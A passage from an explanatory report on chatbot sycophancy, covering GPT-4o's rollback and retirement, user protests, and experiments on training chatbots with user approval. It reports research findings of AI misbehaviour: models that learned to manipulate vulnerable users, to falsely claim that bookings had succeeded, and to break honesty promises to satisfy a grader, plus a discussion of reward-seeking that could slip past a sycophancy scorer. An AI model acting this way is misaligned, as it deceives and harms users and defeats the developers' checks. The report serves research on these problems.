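- give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

OpenAI kept its promise about training when it developed GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report on the model, explains that changing a system prompt has less effect than changing post-training. OpenAI therefore scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast version 0.052 and its slower reasoning version 0.040 (lower is better). In early tests with real users, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often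 to paying users.

The personalities arrived at the same time. TechRound's *Did Sam Altman Remove ChatGPT 4o* lists four: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. OpenAI later added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These give users more choice, but they offer little protection against sycophancy because the people who most want it can turn up the warmth.

OpenAI had also promised to look for problems beyond sycophancy, and it built tests for emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable answers in these difficult test conversations rose from 50.7% for August's default model to 97.6% after an update on 3 October. OpenAI chose conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the first score does not mean that half of ordinary conversations went wrong.

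By March 2026, according to its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI was using simulated users whose messages changed in response to the model's answers. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports no statistically significant decline in performance on emotional reliance from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported an improvement for users under 18. But neither the GPT-5.3 Instant card nor the safety sections of the GPT-5.5 Instant card include a sycophancy score, so readers cannot follow the measure introduced in 2025 from one model to the next.

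Outsiders have little way to check whether OpenAI now lets a tester's unease stop a launch. The commercial pressure to ignore such unease remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

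That pressure also matters for OpenAI's promise about long-term satisfaction, because the company did not say whether it would measure satisfaction by asking people later how much ChatGPT's advice had helped them or by counting how often they came back.

### Sycophancy in later models

OpenAI's own scores for GPT-5 are a weak test of whether the problem went away, because the company trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score. A model trained this way may learn to avoid only the flattery that the scorer detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, accepts that reducing blatant flattery is a large improvement for now, but warns that such training could eventually teach models to flatter people without their noticing. The fall in sycophancy in ordinary conversations with real users is somewhat better evidence.

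In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) present a test for sycophancy and ask developers not to train on it. A program plays a user who wants a particular answer and sends five messages, adjusting the pressure in response to each reply. In one scenario, an employee anxious about a performance review wants help to justify manipulating test data. A second program then judges whether the model gave way without good reason, praised too much or recommended more than the evidence supported.

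GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the 390 sycophancy scenarios. Failure rates for the eight models tested ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers made the scenarios hard on purpose, so these rates don't reflect everyday use and can't be compared with OpenAI's figures from 2025. Of the failures that the judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a fixed set of messages, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-5, could miss a model that starts well and gives in when the user insists.

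Much of the remaining sycophancy seems easy to reduce, but doing so can make models worse at acknowledging users' feelings. When Pulipaka and colleagues added an instruction to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate dropped to 3.1%. But in separate scenarios that tested whether a model acknowledged what users felt, its failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. Another instruction, which asked for both firmness and warmth, brought GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy down to 8.2% without making it colder. Developers can apparently reduce sycophancy without losing warmth, though the researchers had tuned that instruction to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

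Wider studies show no steady rise or fall in sycophancy across model releases. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares three generations of Google's Gemini models and finds average sycophancy scores of 1.43, then 1.83, then 1.48, a small rise followed by a return nearly to the first level. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend by release date.

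Conlon and Schwardmann's 1,500 participants found a chatbot instructed to be extra sycophantic less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were slightly less keen to use it again. This complicates the idea that users always want more flattery. OpenAI's testers, by contrast, had liked HH. Both results may hold if people enjoy moderate validation but tire of more. The extra-sycophantic chatbot was also far more sycophantic than anything on the market, and its users were working through set decision problems, not chatting about their lives.

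### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o for most users. Willison (2025) noted that ordinary users got no transition period. During the launch presentation, OpenAI's staff asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

Users objected immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. A student told Altman that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Others missed GPT-4o as a tool for creative work, or resented losing a choice they had paid for.

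Altman promised the next day to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. By 12 August it was available to all paying users, and he had pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes his admission that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of the model's qualities. He also wrote that people seemed more attached to it than to earlier technologies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*, he wrote that this attachment made him uneasy.

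Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that Turley confirmed in September that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked, including GPT-4o. The switching may have protected some people, but it also gave the protesters a new grievance.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had more of the personality people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates the model's following. Only paying customers had been able to choose GPT-4o since August 2025, so its share among those who could choose it must have been higher. And 0.1% of hundreds of millions of users is still hundreds of thousands of people.

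Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface after the retirement. But Wu found that on 17 February OpenAI removed the interface version that matched the later ChatGPT model, leaving a November 2024 snapshot as the most recent fixed version. OpenAI no longer offered the chatbot that people had been talking to in 2025.

### What the protests reveal about dependence

The protests show that some people cared a great deal about GPT-4o, but it is harder to tell how many of them were emotionally dependent on it.

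*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one, 13% expressed reliance on it for work or creative projects, and 6.3% expressed both. Well over half of the posts fitted none of the study's ten categories. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write for an audience under a protest hashtag may exaggerate, so the 27% is weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general.

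Many of the complaints were typical of customers of any product. Wu analysed 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that people also argued about whether the newer models were adequate replacements and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. Some complaints about coldness may also have been accurate. Pulipaka and colleagues found in an experiment that measures against sycophancy can make a chatbot worse at responding to feelings, so a user who noticed a difference was not necessarily suffering from withdrawal.

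Other posts come closer to dependence. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected Japanese and English comments, includes one from a user who had cried all morning over a lost bond. A single comment cannot establish how long this distress lasted, or whether the chatbot had replaced friends or been the only company available. Finding out would take interviews or repeated surveys of the same people, ideally starting before the model disappeared.

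The protests also do not show that sycophancy created the attachment. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, so people could have grown used to it for many reasons, and they usually praised its warmth. The heavier flattery of the April update had annoyed OpenAI's most vocal users. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, found a similar split in Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Many people found ChatGPT's praise irritating, while some who were isolated or dealing with trauma or mental illness sought its affirmation. If that pattern holds more widely, an average approval rating would be a poor guide to risk, because the people most drawn to affirmation may also be the ones it can hurt most.

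Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI estimated 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT after GPT-5's release. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people. The estimate covers ChatGPT as a whole and is based on OpenAI's own analysis of a sample of conversations, but it does not depend on who chose to protest.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o had its clearest effect on OpenAI, which brought back a model it had measured as more sycophantic than the replacement and took another six months to retire it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that by then some users were making their own substitutes.

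## Experiments that train chatbots on user approval

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update left the role of user ratings unproven, but researchers can test their effect on smaller models. They take a chatbot with ordinary safety training, reward it for winning users' approval and see how its replies change. They have mostly used simulated users, since it would be hard to justify training a chatbot to exploit real people. Their results are therefore better evidence of what approval training can produce than of what it did produce in ChatGPT.

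### What human raters rewarded

The suspicion that training on user approval makes chatbots sycophantic predates the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and they often dropped correct answers when the user merely expressed doubt. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

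To see whether human feedback encouraged sycophancy, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for one of Anthropic's training datasets. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was among the most predictive features, but people also favoured truthful answers, and no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

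Because people can't rate every answer a model produces in training, developers often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which answer people would choose, and use its scores as a reward. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's error usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

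Those figures are close to a worst case. The researchers had used another preference model to pick the most appealing of 4,096 attempts at each sycophantic answer, and a bare correction is not very helpful. Training had mixed effects. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but some was present before it began. When the researchers instead used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds they measured decreased.

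Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically when a mild bias grows. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training on scores learned from people's choices.) In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with a user's false belief scores *Δ* higher than every answer that corrects it. If *β* measures how hard training pushes towards high scores, then:

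odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(*βΔ*)

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). If *βΔ* is 1, training raises the rate to about 40%, and if *βΔ* is 2, to about 65%. A model that started at 1% would reach only about 3% with *βΔ* at 1, because training has little agreement to amplify. Real scores vary from answer to answer, so under strong training a few sycophantic answers with very high scores can outweigh many good corrections, even when corrections score better on average. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that the models' behaviour shifted as a result. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward.

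### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied ratings from users rather than paid raters. A paid rater usually judges someone else's conversation, so the model has no information about the rater. But a user who rates her own conversation has already told the chatbot what she wants, and perhaps what she fears.

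The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta whose replies were almost entirely harmless in most of their tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote tens of thousands of opening situations. Llama replied, and another language model played the user and rated the reply. The researchers then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that can learn from single ratings without comparing replies, to make Llama's replies more like the best-rated ones and less like the worst-rated ones. They repeated this cycle with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

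They used four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking assistance | Asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time | Play down the risks, so that more users try it |
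| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful replies appeared within a few cycles and became more extreme. Training also increased harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one more than three times the size of the Llama model.

The booking result is perhaps the most informative because it has little to do with flattery. Simulated users tended to rate the chatbot poorly when it admitted an error, so it stopped admitting errors. Training on approval can reward any behavior that keeps bad news from the rater.

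In one version of the experiment, the model wrote private notes before each reply. In them, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the situation. Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). They warn that such notes may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so the notes don't establish whether it intends to manipulate anyone.

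### Why it pays to single out a few users

In the first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is implausible for therapy conversations, since many people would appreciate a chatbot that told them a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users into "gameable" users, who would reward harmful encouragement, and users who would not. Background notes described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

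Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when the notes did not describe anyone as gullible. This is individualized manipulation that the developer in the simulation had not asked for.

An invented example shows why training can favour it. Suppose approval runs from 0 to 1. Manipulative replies raise it by 0.4 among the 2% of users who are vulnerable and lower it by 0.2 among the rest. The change in average approval is:

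- if the chatbot manipulates everyone: 0.02 × 0.4 − 0.98 × 0.2 = −0.188
- if it manipulates only the vulnerable: 0.02 × 0.4 = +0.008

With these numbers, manipulating everyone would raise average approval only if more than a third of users were vulnerable. Manipulating only the vulnerable users raises it however few there are, and the chatbot doesn't have to identify them very accurately. Among a million users, 20,000 would be vulnerable. The chatbot could manipulate all of them, and almost 40,000 other people by mistake, and average approval would still be higher than when it started.

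A company would hardly notice average approval rising from 0.700 to 0.708, and might see it as an improvement if it did. Training can still pick up the difference because it works on individual replies, and with a vulnerable user the manipulative reply scores 0.4 higher. Li, Jiang and Liu make the general point that an average can conceal harm to a subgroup, but that searching through subgroups can produce false alarms unless researchers design the analysis well.

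### What safety data and automated judges changed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing in ordinary safety training. In each cycle they added examples from two public datasets of good and bad answers, up to three-quarters of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

The researchers next had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before the model could learn from them. They gave GPT-4o-mini a general instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and in one version they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New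 York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini missed much of this. In therapy conversations, it removed most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned from the borderline ones that passed to encourage harm.

Existing public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did little to reveal the problem. Even the most harmful models often scored about the same as the original, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ at all. The added safety data improved some scores without removing the harm. A general sycophancy test before a release could therefore miss targeted manipulation. Automated judges could detect the more blatant harm when they read replies to prompts like those used in training. Developers can easily run this check, but outsiders usually don't have the prompts.

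### How far to trust simulated users

The experiment's main weakness is that no real person rated the chatbot. The researchers decided which simulated users would reward harmful replies, and wrote the user descriptions so that a model could tell these users from the others. Real vulnerable people may be harder to recognise, or may give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that encourages a habit they are trying to break. The researchers also call their action-advice setup unrealistic, because the simulated users who took the harmful action always had a good experience.

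Williams and colleagues reply that the simulation needs to be realistic for only a small minority of users. This is a fair answer to the objection that most people would not reward such replies, but it doesn't show that a model could identify that minority in real conversations, which it would have to do to target them. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism, though in a setting with much lower stakes.

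The experiment also provides little evidence about emotional dependence, because most conversations had one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models of different sizes. Half of their simulated users were gameable. The training method also differed. Williams and colleagues had collected 160 conversations per cycle and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so a rare harmful reply could strongly influence the model if it scored well. Eshuijs and colleagues instead compared five replies to the same prompt, which mostly reinforced what the model was already likely to write.

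Harmful targeting still appeared, but its relation to model size depended on the setting. Larger models exploited gameable users less in therapy conversations (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) and more in action advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to features such as whether the prompt cast the model as a therapist and whether the model had to infer a user's weakness from how they wrote. Perhaps larger models are better at picking up hints. In therapy conversations, many of them earned high ratings without encouraging harm, so rewarding approval can lead to manipulation but doesn't have to. Most safety benchmarks failed to predict which models would behave harmfully. The exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted this well in action advice.

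Two studies come closer to real feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to attract "love" reactions from users. People tended to leave these reactions at the end of a conversation, and the chatbot began saying goodbye too often. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily. This habit was unintended but harmless, and it suggests that training on approval does not always prolong conversations.

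In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model on ratings that people from many countries had given chatbots in 2023. Two years after those ratings, 530 of the same people talked to several versions of the model without knowing which was which, and they preferred the trained versions. On a ten-point scale, an automated grader scored the trained versions 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for "relationship-seeking" (acting like a friend and encouraging an emotional connection). People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait.

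The study is good evidence that training on ordinary people's preferences makes a chatbot somewhat more sycophantic, but not that flattery is the main thing people want. A rough combination of its estimates suggests that the extra sycophancy raised ratings by about 1.1 points on a 100-point scale, while the more specific answers raised them by about 2.2. Training a version on each person's own ratings also added little to training on everyone's.

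Kirk and colleagues then had GPT-4o play each participant, which makes their study a useful check on simulated users. The simulated users valued sycophancy about as much as the real ones did. But when they held their own conversations, they picked the same favourite as the person they were imitating only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Williams and colleagues' simulation may therefore be roughly right about the average appeal of flattery. It is much less certain that simulated users can show how particular people will respond, which is what targeting depends on.

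### How people rated real conversations with Claude

Anthropic has looked for similar patterns in actual use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They used automated classifiers and summaries so that researchers did not read them without users' permission.

Researchers looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe form was reality distortion, for example when Claude confirmed a delusional belief. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. At the same rate of severe reality distortion potential, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a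 day would have about 76,000 that could severely distort someone's view of reality.

The risk depended heavily on the subject. Counting moderate cases, the researchers found disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. Claude distorted reality mainly by validating what users already believed, and less often by inventing facts. Users usually asked for the validation and then built on it.

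These figures mostly describe risk. Evidence that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and evidence that a user had acted in ways that did not reflect their own values appeared in 0.018%. The second group included people who sent messages Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. Both figures are probably too low, because people seldom return to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly.

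The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average in conversations with signs that someone had acted against their own values, and many of those contained expressions of regret. Users apparently gave lower ratings when they noticed that something had gone wrong, and someone who has just adopted a false belief is unlikely to notice.

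Developers who trained on these ratings without correction would probably reward some harmful validation. But the study doesn't show that manipulative replies caused the higher ratings. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. People who ask for validation may also be more likely to give any reply a thumbs-up. Anthropic was also studying its own product, though it published its classification instructions so that others could repeat the analysis elsewhere.

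Another test in the study suggests that developers can weaken the incentive. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and generated 32 replies to each. They then used one of Anthropic's preference models, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to choose among them. The model did not fully reproduce the bias in users' ratings. Its choices did not substantially raise the share of disempowering replies, but they did not substantially lower it either.

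*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, a position paper by Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), explains why better signals are hard to find. By the time regret or progress towards a goal appears, a developer can't easily tell which reply contributed to it. The paper proposes an optional mode that developers would train and test on people's long-term well-being. The woman with the candle shop could choose to have the chatbot coach her and challenge her plan, and she could still overrule the chatbot.

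### Sycophancy without approval training

These experiments do not show that approval training is the only cause of sycophancy. Pre-training could also cause it, since human writing contains many examples of people agreeing with each other. So could training models to follow instructions. The woman with the candle shop asked the chatbot to tell her she was right, and a model trained to follow instructions might do so even if no user had ever rated its responses.

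*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities on 13 model versions from five families, some straight from pre-training and others from later stages. The models answered multiple-choice questions. Sometimes the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and sometimes the user objected after the model had answered.

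Every model that had only been pre-trained shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Training on user approval can't explain this, because these models had not had any. Mentioning an answer without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement, so some of the shift was not deference.

When a user doubted a correct answer without giving a reason, models that had only been pre-trained mostly kept their answer. The released models gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly. Models began giving in this way as soon as developers had trained them to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Preference training then reduced the behaviour in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in the OLMo 2 family.

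Yao and colleagues can't say which part of the training caused the change. Their results also come mainly from small models that answered with a single letter, which is very different from praising someone's business plan. But the results are enough to reject the simple claim that sycophancy starts with user ratings. Removing thumbs-up data would not necessarily stop a chatbot from apologising for a correct answer.

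A third explanation is that flattery is part of a persona, a character the model learned to imitate from its training text, and that later training makes this persona more or less prominent. Yao and colleagues cite research by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who found a pattern of internal activity linked to sycophancy very early in a model's pre-training. The pattern was unchanged after the later stages of training.

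These explanations are compatible with the one based on approval. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training on a biased reward multiplies any existing tendency to agree, and pre-training or example answers could supply that tendency. The different causes may also produce different behaviours. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) compared three proposed types of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A program that saw only the replies identified the type 57.8% of the time, but the types could be separated perfectly using the model's internal activity. A remedy for one type might therefore not affect another.

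The disagreement is partly about measurement. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways researchers measure sycophancy and criticises the field for not testing whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. A result about chatbots abandoning their quiz answers may not apply to excessive praise, or vice versa.

### Models that pursue the score itself

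A model trained on rewards may also learn to work out what its scorer rewards and aim for that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that focused on abilities and included no safety training.

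Reward-seeking is hard to detect from ordinary behaviour, because a model that seeks a high score and one that follows its developer's intent act alike whenever the scoring rewards what the developer intends. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the model on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. One set of documents stated that the grader, the program that scores answers, rewarded finishing a task, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set stated the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

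A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also sided more and more with the grader over users or developers.

These tests did not use user ratings, and OpenAI does not release models without safety training, so the results are not direct evidence about flattery in ChatGPT. Seeking reward also differs from trying to please people. A model that optimized only for its score would be blunt with a user if it predicted that the grader would prefer bluntness. Højmark and colleagues suggest that the same model might use rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training.

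Their findings complicate OpenAI's remedy for GPT-5, which was to train against a sycophancy score. A reward-seeking model could learn to flatter less only where it expected a grader to object. Researchers could use the same method to test for this, by giving two copies of a chatbot opposite beliefs about whether their grader rewards flattery and comparing their replies to a user who wants to hear that she is right.

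## Experiments on how chatbots change their users

Flattery from a chatbot does harm only if it changes what people think, feel or do. Since 2025, several research groups have tested for such changes by comparing volunteers given a sycophantic or affectionate chatbot with volunteers given a different version. Most of the average effects were small, and the experiments lasted between one conversation and four weeks.

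### Advice after a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that across 11 models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where writers ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts that users described, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

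These percentages are easy to misread. In an earlier version of the paper, released under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the models had to judge the Reddit posts with a bare verdict, which is not how a chatbot normally gives advice. For the harmful acts, the 47% covers only replies that explicitly took a side. A typical model took a side on 1,432 of the 6,560 statements and endorsed the act in 47% of those replies, or roughly one in ten of all its replies. Many of the other replies simply answered the question, which a user might still take as approval. The researchers found the same general pattern when they counted these replies in other ways.

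The researchers then tested whether approval changes people's minds. In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The first version endorsed actions about as often as leading commercial chatbots do. People who talked to it later rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than people who talked to the other version. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour.

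The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute and read a single reply. This is presumably because people find it easier to change their minds about a stranger's quarrel than about their own. Participants' sense of being right rose by 2.04 points in one experiment and 1.53 in the other, and their willingness to make amends fell by 1.45 and 1.03. In letters they wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

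Participants liked the version that agreed with them. In the live conversations, they rated its answers 9% higher for quality, trusted it 8% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. In one of the imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its agreement influenced them just as much. Labeling a chatbot as AI is therefore unlikely to protect users from flattery.

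The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared sycophantic replies with replies that disapproved of the user, so the difference between them combines the effect of praise with the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live conversations, the researchers heard only one side of each conflict, so it is also unclear who was in the wrong. Some participants who left more convinced that they were right may have been right, and a chatbot instructed to condemn everyone also gives poor advice.

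The "dependence" in the paper's title is also weaker than emotional dependence. The researchers asked people how likely they were to use the model again, but people may want to reuse a tool simply because it is useful. They did not measure whether anyone used the model again, became distressed without it or saw less of their friends.

### Three weeks of agreement

A later set of experiments included a neutral chatbot and lasted longer. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, recruited a sample of Americans that matched the census for age, gender and ethnicity. The 1,364 people in the analysis either used no chatbot or had 12 conversations over three weeks with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. A second program removed validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies. To invite bad advice,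 the researchers chose topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

At the start, people generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to a chatbot. This preference was 0.37 points weaker, on a seven-point scale, among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 points compared with 5.70). Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was 0.19 for advice and 0.20 for satisfaction. With a *d* of 0.20, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen user of the neutral one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

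The sycophantic chatbot had no significant effect on most other outcomes, including time spent with other people, how well people felt others understood them, and intellectual humility (a readiness to accept that one might be wrong). It did not make people rate themselves further above average, and emotional well-being was similar with all three chatbots. Of the four primary outcomes the researchers named in advance, only the preference for advice from people changed. They had also planned to measure social satisfaction, but as an exploratory outcome, so that result in particular needs replication.

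The researchers attribute the drop in satisfaction to a chatbot that always seems to understand making other people look worse by comparison. Users of the neutral chatbot felt that people understood them better than the chatbot did, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot, this gap was only 0.13 points, and its size statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The researchers did not vary the gap directly, so this does not prove their explanation, but a separate experiment with 592 people gives it some support. After one sycophantic conversation, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (*d* = 0.18), and they felt less need to discuss the problem further (*d* = 0.26).

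Another result from the same team limits what one can conclude from the earlier study of quarrels. In an experiment with 1,099 participants, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues had measured different outcomes, so both results can be correct. But some of the earlier effect may have come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic, rather than from the sycophantic one making them less so.

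In the last experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabeled chatbots and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. So people can prefer a flattering chatbot without thinking its advice is better, and a developer who counts only their choices would miss this.

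### A month with ChatGPT

The experiments on sycophancy provide little evidence about emotional dependence. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab jointly ran the largest study of ChatGPT and dependence, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed the study. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked.

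News reports and later papers often cite the study for its finding that heavy users were lonelier. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so that finding is only a correlation.

| Comparison | Assigned at random? | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Either voice against text | Yes | Less loneliness and dependence with a voice, at equal daily use |
| Personal topics against free choice | Yes | Slightly more loneliness but less dependence, at equal daily use |
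| More daily use against less | No | More loneliness and dependence, less contact with people |
| End of the month against the start | No | Slightly less loneliness, but also less contact with people |

The randomized effects were small. No coefficient for a voice or for personal topics exceeded 0.11, on scales that ran to four or five points. People with the engaging voice were less dependent than those who used text, which does not support the idea that a warmer chatbot creates more dependence.

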